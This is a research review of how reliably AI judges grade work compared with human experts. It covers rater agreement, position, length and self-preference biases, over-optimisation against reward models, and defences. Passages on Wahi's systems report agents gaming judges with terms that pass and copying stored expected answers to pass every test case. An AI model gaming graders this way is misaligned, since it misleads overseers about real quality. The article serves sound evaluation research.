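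Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested AI judges on short factual answers. Five language models answered the same 3,800 questions, taken from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten physicians, who could see the answer on the flashcard, labelled the models' answers correct or incorrect. All ten labelled answers to the same 200 questions, and the team used these labels to compare nine AI judges with the physicians' majority verdict.

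The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69. Physicians averaged 0.71 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. The weakest judge, a much smaller model, scored 0.33. Four of the five judges that had also answered the questions rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated judges did.

### Law

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) studied freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 received the facts of each case and wrote a legal assessment. Three senior law students and three AI judges then rated 60 of these assessments, covering 22 cases. They recorded whether each of the four steps in the court's usual reasoning was present and rated its thoroughness from 1 to 5. The students had the court's own reasoning for comparison.

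The AI judges agreed with the students 96% to 98% of the time on whether a step was present. But nearly every step was present, so a judge that always answered yes would have done about as well.

The AI judges agreed with each other on thoroughness much more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each AI judge's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were consistent but could not replace people.

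The figures do not show that another student would have done better. If we treat the students' alpha as a correlation, the formula used for the physics essays suggests that a fourth student would have had a correlation of about 0.14 with the average of the other three. The students also gave mostly 4s and 5s and were within a point of each other 87% of the time, so there was little difference in quality for anyone to detect. The AI judges agreed with each other more closely, which suggests they shared a standard that the students did not.

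### Business and professional work

In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks based on real cases, such as a personnel decision that has to involve a German works council. Each task came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Six models answered every task, and two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro then graded the same answers.

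The study measures rank-order agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of answers that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between two experts was 0.34 to 0.43, depending on whether they ranked the answers directly, scored them or used the checklist. Tau between the AI judge and a single expert was 0.47 to 0.51. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.34 means two experts agreed on the order of 67% of pairs, and 0.47 means the AI judge and an expert agreed on about 74%.

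Arnal and colleagues do not accept this as evidence that the AI judge is more representative than an expert. They point out that it exaggerated the differences between models, giving the best an average of 4.54 out of 5 and the worst 2.72, where experts gave 4.14 and 3.04. Exaggeration alone would not raise tau, which ignores the size of the differences. But a judge that recognised the stronger models' style and always ranked them higher would agree with experts fairly often, since those models usually did give better answers. A better test is whether the judge gives low scores to poor answers from usually strong models.

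*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested an OpenAI grader, based on GPT-5, on professional work from 44 occupations. The work included spreadsheets, slides and design files, and experts needed more than an hour on average to compare the results for one task. On a set of 220 tasks, the grader chose between an AI's work and a professional's. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. These figures exclude 12 tasks that the grader could not reliably handle, for example because they required internet access.

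The grader did worse on work by strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it favoured work like its own. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to distinguish from a professional's. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, although a newer model might do better.

### Comparing the results

The studies use different measures, so their figures are comparable only within a row. Figures in the AI column often compare the AI's verdicts with the average or majority verdict of several people, which is easier to match than one person's.

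| Work | Measure | People with people | AI with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics plots | Spearman's correlation | about 0.8 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| German clinical answers | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 (best judge) |
| HealthBench, 52 cases | F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Professional tasks | Agreement | 71% | 66% |
| Executive decisions | Kendall's tau | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| Legal assessments | Alpha (people), Spearman's correlation (AI) | 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
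| Physics essays | Spearman's correlation | 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

AI judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other on most of this work, including work on which people hardly agreed. The three common explanations for why they judge some kinds of work better than others are explicit criteria, access to a correct answer, and agreement among human experts.

### Explicit criteria

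An AI judge might do well whenever someone has written down exactly what to look for. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives some support for this, since its AI judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 specific checklist items about a medical assistant's answers. In *EuroExec*, agreement among the experts and between the experts and the AI judge was also highest when they used a checklist.

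But the Durham judges did best on plots, which had only a general scale from 0 to 5, and marking guidance did not help them rank the essays. An AI judge can also do better on some criteria than on others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

A direct experiment also did not show that clearer criteria bring AI judges closer to human ratings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges apply the criteria from three existing datasets, including HealthBench. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the judges, then rewrote the criteria on which the five disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha but did not bring them closer to the human ratings. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among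 the judges nor agreement with the human ratings clearly improved.

The rewriting model never saw the human ratings, so it may have made the criteria clearer without making them closer to what people meant. Criteria rewritten by experts might work better. In Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, the Cardiff and Melbourne researchers suggest describing each mark bracket objectively instead of using words such as "good" and "excellent", but they have not tested this. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so better wording may have limited effects there.

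### A correct answer

There is stronger evidence that a correct solution helps AI judges. The Durham judges made much smaller errors with a correct solution than with a false one, and only the solution differed between those two tests. They also made smaller errors than when they marked without a solution, but this evidence is less certain because the instructions changed too. Even without a solution, the judges ordered the answers well, so they don't always need one to tell better work from worse.

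AI judges did better on questions than on essays, but this experiment does not test whether that is because the questions have correct answers. A strong model can often work out the answer to a physics question itself, whereas an essay on quantum mechanics has no single answer. The questions and essays also differ in length, in who wrote them and in how people marked them. Yeadon and colleagues therefore do not claim that format alone explains their results.

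### Agreement among experts

Agreement between human markers fits the overall pattern best, but this is partly because noisy human marks can hide an AI judge's ability. A proper test of AI judges on the Durham essays would need much more reliable human marks. The correlation between markers was 0.054, so each script would need about 31 markers for their average to correlate at 0.8 with what their judgements have in common.

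The Japanese medical results suggest that better human labels can make a large difference, since graders scored 0.85 against verdicts that had been reviewed further and 0.67 against the original English ones. But the language, the criteria and some of the graders also differed. Borgohain and Mariathas found another possible way to improve labels. Physicians' odds of disagreeing about a reply were more than twice as high when the medical question was ambiguous or lacked context, while genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. Adding the missing context could therefore help somewhat, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

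People also tend to agree more when there is a correct answer, so it is hard to separate the effect of human agreement from that of having a correct answer. The German physicians had an alpha of 0.60 on whether answers were correct but only 0.21 on how difficult the same questions were. The legal study is a partial exception, because its raters could compare answers with the court's reasoning but still agreed little, and the AI judges' agreement with them was also weak. This suggests that a reference text is not enough if people interpret it differently.

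The quality of the work varied more in some studies than in others, which complicates all three explanations. Work is easier to rank when some of it is much worse than the rest. On a scale of 100, the human marks had a standard deviation of 22 points for the plots and only 6 for the essays. AI-generated plots averaged 41 marks out of 70 and students' plots 64, so a judge could have done fairly well just by telling the two groups apart. This would have helped little with the essays, because human-written and AI-written ones got almost the same average mark. Scores also varied little in *DischargeBench* (2026), where physicians and the AI judge gave most conversations about leaving hospital 4 or 5 out of 5, so they agreed on the general level but could not reliably rank the conversations.

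The data suggest that AI judges make fewer errors when they are given a correct answer, and that clearer written criteria do not reliably bring their judgments closer to people's. The data cannot separate the effects of how much people agree, whether a correct answer exists, and how widely quality varies. A study could separate them by choosing essays and questions with the same spread of marks and having many people mark each one.

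### Finding the verdicts a person should check

Even on suitable work, some verdicts need a human check, and AI judges rarely indicate which ones. The German physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never declined.

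Disagreement between several AI judges can be a better signal of error. On the Durham school and textbook questions, the judges' marks tended to differ more where their combined mark was further off (a correlation of 0.85). If a person correctly re-marked the 20% of answers with the most disagreement, the total error would fall by 59%. The average error on the remaining answers would be 6.5% of the available marks, about half the original average across all answers.

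Disagreement between judges helps to find errors on questions with one right answer, because at least one of the judges must be wrong. The correlation between disagreement and error was weaker for the university exams (0.40) and close to zero for the plots (0.13). For the essays it was negative (−0.28), so sending the most disputed scripts to a person would have caught fewer errors than choosing scripts at random.

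## Systematic errors, and training against an AI judge

The four views also differ on whether an AI judge's mistakes average out. Random mistakes do, but systematic mistakes skew the result in one direction, so more verdicts only make people more confident in a wrong result. Systematic mistakes do even more harm in training, because a system trained on a judge's scores can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates.

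### Position bias

Position bias has shrunk more than any other systematic error. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured it in older and newer judges with the same prompts. They swapped the two answers and counted how many verdicts changed. Some verdicts also change when a judge sees the same prompt twice, so they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted those changes:

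excess = share of verdicts that change after the swap − share that change on a plain repeat

A judge's excess is the percentage of verdicts it changes after a swap minus the percentage it changes on a repeat. A judge that changes 10% after a swap and 4% on a repeat has an excess of 6 points. All five judges from 2026, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an excess of 6 points or less. Of two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one had an excess of 37 points and the other 21.

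A judge can show little position bias on one task and a lot on another. Norman and colleagues found that their 21 judges were between 0.2 and 19 points away from an even split, with Claude Haiku 4.5 only about 4 points away when it compared chatbot answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) had the same model compare summaries from SummEval and found 908 pairs on which its verdicts for the two orders conflicted. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on 142 pairs and leaned much less towards either position.

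Position bias can also return when developers switch to a cheaper kind of judge. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language-model judges, but all eight had position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. Two of them were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which showed none when it judged in the ordinary way.

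Some software saves money by reading a judge's verdict from the probabilities of the first word it would write. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this exaggerates position bias. On 924 pairs where the judge would not have begun with a verdict, swapping the two answers changed the first-word verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge was allowed to finish writing. The method barely affected accuracy in most of the paper's tests, so it misleads people who audit a judge more than people who use one.

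The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge for a verdict in both orders. This cancels a pure preference for one position and shows which verdicts are doubtful. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench. They were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it did, which is no better than guessing.

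Judging each pair in both orders to correct for position bias can leave no winner, because developers usually count conflicting verdicts as ties. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that four families of older open models gave conflicting verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, leaving those comparisons without a winner. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points for three models on a set of deliberately misleading pairs, perhaps partly because of such ties.

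### Length, tone and citations

Early AI judges tended to prefer longer answers. Length had almost no correlation with the verdict (under 0.011) among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a strong link for medical answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position and the model that wrote it.

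A long medical answer may deserve a better rank because it covers more. Doctors had not finished reviewing these answers, so the study cannot show how much of the effect was a mistake. Padding an existing answer is a cleaner test because it adds length but nothing useful. When Lukassen and colleagues did this, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, but all five 2026 judges penalized them, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer.

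Judges also differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. In *Judging the Judges*, three of five models preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral. All five usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut short, so most of the bias involved padding.

Trained reward models show a similar reversal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of maths solutions in which only one was correct. An AllenAI model built on Llama picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was the concise one and 56% when it was the verbose one. DeBERTa, an older type of model, picked it 50% of the time when it was concise and 84% when it was verbose. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's length preference before trying to correct it.

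Tone and citations still sway AI judges at least as much as before. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the 2026 language-model judges. Across the tests of tone and padding, the five language-model judges' average accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

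Some of this fall may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. The newer judges also tended to reject a better answer once it carried an invented citation, but this too may be reasonable, because the source did not exist. A test with real citations would help settle this.

### Leniency towards wrong answers

An AI judge may recognise good work and still miss most of the bad work. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

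If a judge accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects only 25% of invalid feedback, a 20-point difference between two systems in the share of their feedback that is valid shrinks to about 4 points in the share the judge accepts. The judge's overall accuracy would hide this problem, because it is still right about 89% of the time when 90% of a system's feedback is valid.

Models that were good at a task were not necessarily good at catching mistakes in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of invalid feedback, the highest rate of any model tested, but it also had the lowest rate of accepting valid feedback, at 83.8%.

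AICET's models date from 2025, but there are similar reports about newer ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running AI systems that rewrite their own instructions, using models released in 2026. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, although it kept using up memory until it crashed, and a human expert gave it 1. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. This judge had identified the relevant code but treated a fault as a strength, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

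### Preference for a model's own writing

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2. All eight models had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places. Five of them show why the share of comparisons a model awards to itself is a poor measure:

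| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Bias towards its own answers | Share of comparisons it awarded to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose its own answer, but the other judges usually ranked that answer highly too. Qwen rarely chose its own answer but ranked it slightly higher than the other judges did.

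The bias appeared even though the main test hid the models' names. Revealing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the average bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The judges were apparently responding to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they used.

Awuni and colleagues suggest familiarity as a cause. In their panel, each family of models gave its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other families gave them. On average, a judge assigned each word of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned each word of another family's. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Adding human opinions of the answers to the analysis barely changed the effect, so differences in quality that people could see do not explain it.

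A judge's preference for its own text can extend to models trained on that text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour systems trained on text from the judge itself, from a model descended from it, or from another model in its family. Many developers use a strong model both to write training data and to judge the result, so this bias can affect evaluations even when no model judges its own text.

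Other studies find a less uniform pattern. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. The paper defined bias as how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.229.

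These results depend on what counts as equal quality. Two other AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers, and a pair counted as equal if the two answers' average scores were within a quarter of a point out of ten. If those judges overrated Claude's style, Claude's answers in the "equal" pairs were slightly worse, and Claude was right to reject them. Such an error is possible, since human experts agreed with the grouping on only 79.8% of a set of difficult pairs.

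Another explanation is that a model favours its own wrong answer because it is guessing. When a model gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to tell which of two answers to that question is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. On one set of chatbot questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% probability of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. About half of the earlier findings that the paper rechecked were no longer statistically significant.

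Self-preference may also depend on the type of task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no effect in four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions. Overall, the evidence suggests that some models favour their own writing, to widely varying degrees, and that many early estimates were too high.

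Even a moderate self-preference can change a ranking when a model is the only judge of its own work. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026), GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, the second-lowest rate among the four models it judged. Judges from three other companies put GPT-5.5's rate at 30%, the third-lowest.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

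One response to these biases is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of items. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

Now suppose the judges always give the same verdict on 70% of the items and are independent on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.7, and the majority is right only 82.9% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 89.6%). Even an unlimited number of such judges would be right only 86% of the time.

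Voting can also increase the error rate on items that mislead most judges. If each of five independent judges has a 70% chance of getting an item wrong, the majority gets it wrong 84% of the time.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation by asking the same judge for several verdicts, with some randomness in its wording. On a set of misleading pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Asking the smallest Qwen3 model five times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

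These correlations are between repeated verdicts from one model, so they should be higher than those between different models. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have, although the study gives no correlation for them. A second sign of shared errors comes from Lukassen and colleagues. Prompts that swayed the typed decision models more easily also tended to sway the 2026 language-model judges more easily, with a correlation of 0.95. The two groups are related, since many typed decision models are retrained language models, but the judges came from several companies.

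Majority voting did little to correct the judges' leniency in AICET's study. Even with 14 judges, it only reduced the largest error in a system's estimated quality from 17.6 to 14.8 points. If nearly every judge accepts bad work, the majority will too.

Afrasyab's medical study directly tested whether agreement among a panel's judges shows that their verdicts are right. It took 50 conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A safe reply would point out that information was missing, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. Four AI systems replied to each conversation, and four judges from different companies decided whether each reply was appropriate. Pairs of judges agreed 88% of the time on average, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.65.

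Two independent clinicians then assessed 50 of the replies without seeing the AI verdicts. The four AI judges each approved between 66% and 84% of these replies, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the more lenient one 70%. Even among the 31 replies that all four AI judges approved, the stricter clinician approved only 74%.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The clinicians agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47), and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second clinician. The deletion often cut a message in the middle of a word and sometimes left enough information to answer the question. Still, the panel's mistakes relative to the stricter clinician were mostly in the same direction, so adding similar judges would not have removed them.

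### Choosing and training for high scores

An error that is rare in ordinary use can become common once a system selects for high scores. The judge in the calibration examples accepts 30% of wrong answers. If a system makes eight attempts at a problem it can't solve, and each wrong answer has an independent 30% chance of being accepted, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. A developer who keeps an accepted answer would therefore end up with a wrong one 94% of the time.

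In *over-optimisation*, the score rises but the work does not improve. The standard experiment comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by the OpenAI researchers Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Human labels for every step would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels.

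They then raised the proxy's score in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to produce answers that the proxy scores highly. Both methods improved the gold score at first. With further optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score levelled off and then fell.

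The gold score followed simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score and d measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones. The number α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For best-of-n selection, d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives:

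| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

In this example, choosing from 10,000 answers gives slightly worse results than choosing from 10 and takes a thousand times as much computation. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, allowed more optimisation before quality fell. The models were small by current standards and the "true" quality was a model's score, so the experiment is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for where the peak lies today.

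Rewards based on rubrics can fail in the same way. The self-play system *SCOPE*, for example, needed a penalty on long answers to stop its results from collapsing. A rubric limits the ways a system can earn points, but an answer can meet every criterion and still be poor.

In Wahi's systems, AI agents optimise their own instructions. One system had to find and explain problems in contracts and similar documents, and a judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. An optimiser found that explanations using certain terms were more likely to pass, so it instructed the system to use them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding problems.

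In another case, the optimiser tried different instructions for a judge of code and kept the version with the smallest error. That version left out the scoring rubric, so the judge produced text without scores, and the software filled in a 3 for every rating. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. This was a form of best-of-n selection in which the fault was in the software around the judge.

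The agents also bypassed the judge. When they had access to stored results from earlier tests, they copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases in one set, compared with 68.1% without that access. Wahi's figures come from one engineer's systems, mostly with small test sets, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

A system can even get worse in a single round of feedback. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a model revised answers that had to meet fixed constraints. Its original answers met 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not been given the task, they met only 70%, and more rounds lowered this further. When the model revised its answers without feedback, they met 87%. The judge probably suggested changes that looked sensible but broke constraints it had not been given. Its feedback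 did nearly as much damage when it was given the user's request but not the constraints.

### Defences and how well they work

A detailed rubric reduces some biases considerably. In Yu and colleagues' test of misleading length, formatting and tone, a rubric made all nine models more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 36% to 75% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 50% to 84%, but even the best judge got about one pair in six wrong.

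Rubrics did not reduce every bias. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges given five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, favoured their own answers by an average of 1.22 places, compared with 1.26 in a smaller test without criteria. A rubric may work better when it lists what a particular answer must contain, because general criteria leave more room for a judge's own preferences. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges pick a winner on each of five criteria and then counted the wins, which reduced the bias of strongly biased models by 31.5% on average.

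Whether an AI judge explains its reasoning before or after scoring can matter more than the wording of its instructions. Wahi revised a code-judging rubric four times without improving the judge's agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge explain its reasoning first raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that engineers had calibrated on a small set, so this is only partly evidence of better agreement with people.

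Developers can also correct a reward model directly. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy from 56% to 76% when the correct solution was verbose. Its accuracy on concise correct solutions stayed at about 81%. This matters because a cruder correction, such as subtracting points for every extra word, could replace one bias with its opposite.

Judges are better at detecting factual errors when they are given the material an answer relies on. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check claims with and without the source. Their balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, was 57% to 59% without it and 78% to 80% with it. The cheapest judge with the source did far better than the most expensive one without it. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge still found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

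*Fixed checks* are rules that a computer applies without a language model, such as running code or confirming that a document still has the required sections. Wahi's later design rejects any change that fails a fixed check, even if the AI judge approves it. Over about 50 rounds, the checks and test results blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that cut a system's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also added a test case that no system could pass honestly, so a perfect score was a sign of cheating. Fixed checks can't measure whether an explanation is insightful, and Wahi lists several of the judge's errors that no fixed check prevents.

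A panel can use a stricter voting rule when its members are too lenient. AICET rejected feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges objected, which cut the largest error in a system's estimated quality from 14.8 points under majority voting to 2.8. The rule suits judges that rarely object to good work, but it could reject too much if the judges were stricter.

A *held-out judge* scores the results but is not used in training. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score stays flat or falls, the system has probably begun to exploit the training judge. The gold model was the held-out judge in the 2022 experiment. In practice, a held-out judge may share the training judge's errors, so it should at least come from a different model family. Afrasyab's panel suggests that even this may not be enough.

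Held-out test cases offer similar protection. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 on the 19 held back, so the gain seems real. Most of the other tests held back only four to eight cases, too few to show anything but a severe failure. Held-out cases also would not reveal an error in the judge, since the same judge marks both groups.

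Fresh human labels are the only defence here that does not rely on another model or on a rule written in advance. AICET used human labels for the feedback of five systems to estimate each judge's leniency and correct for it. The labelling took about 200 hours. The largest error fell to 1.2 points, less than half the largest error under the stricter voting rule.

However, labels collected before training can become outdated. A judge might reject 70% of a system's bad answers at first. As the system learns which bad answers the judge accepts, it produces more of those, and the judge may then reject only 20%. A correction based on the original 70% would make the system look much better than it is. People therefore need to label new answers periodically during training, especially the highest-scoring ones, where the judge's errors are most likely to occur. This is even more important when someone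 gains from a high score, because people can deliberately manipulate AI judges.

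## Judging work that people cannot check

Fresh human labels protect against an AI judge's errors only if people can tell good work from bad. AI systems now produce physics calculations that few specialists can follow and proofs that nobody has had time to read. When an AI judge and a human expert disagree about such work, the expert may be wrong.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. The team gave the problems to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, and at first thought it had got several wrong. When the physicists rechecked their own solutions to those problems, they found and corrected subtle errors, and Astra's answers turned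 out to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

The better an AI system gets, the more often its disagreements with a human expert are the expert's mistakes. Suppose an expert's solutions are right 95% of the time, and the expert's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it is right in only about 10% of their disagreements. If it is right 98% of the time, it is right in about 71% of them. A developer who counted every disagreement as an AI error would score the second system at 93% instead of 98%.

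The physicists could still resolve these disagreements, because they could tell from the AI's answers which solutions to recheck and had the skill to find the mistakes. Rechecking disagreements cannot reveal an error that the expert and the AI share. Such errors are unlikely here because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

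Faulty marking also affects other tests in the field. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts who re-graded the results found that some evaluations were broken and that leading models had nearly reached the top of the main benchmarks. Even with a correct answer key, a wrong argument can produce the right number. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of physics derivations, therefore does not treat a matching number as proof that an argument is valid.

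### Whether judging is easier than doing

People could still supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are if judging work is easier than producing it. For some tasks it clearly is. In a large network, it may take a very long search to find a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained language models to score such routes, and they learned to recognise valid ones even though they could not find any.

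For other tasks, judging an answer is harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, but a judge must be able to tell whether any given answer is acceptable. For example, it is easy to write a one-line program that never crashes, but it can be very hard to tell whether someone else's long program ever will. Similarly, a scientist who can write one good research plan may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar plan would work.

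Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of this *generation–verification gap*. In the computational version, checking a solution takes less work than finding it. In the aesthetic version, people can recognise great prose that they could not write. In the factual version, recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. To study this last version, they taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could state it, and during later training on unrelated material they kept the ability to recognise it longer than the ability to state it.

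In one experiment, models trained on a changed version of a fact stated the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. An AI judge that answers a question correctly may therefore still accept an outdated answer to it.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether AI judges can mark questions they cannot answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with model answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts decided which of six models' answers were correct, and five of those models then acted as judges. In one test, each judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The table gives its agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa:

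| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

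GPT-4o judged answers well only when it had answered the question correctly itself. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference made its judgments worse. Giving it a correct reference restored most of its agreement with the experts, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the poor results. Part of the improvement may be due to the experts using the same reference answers when they marked.

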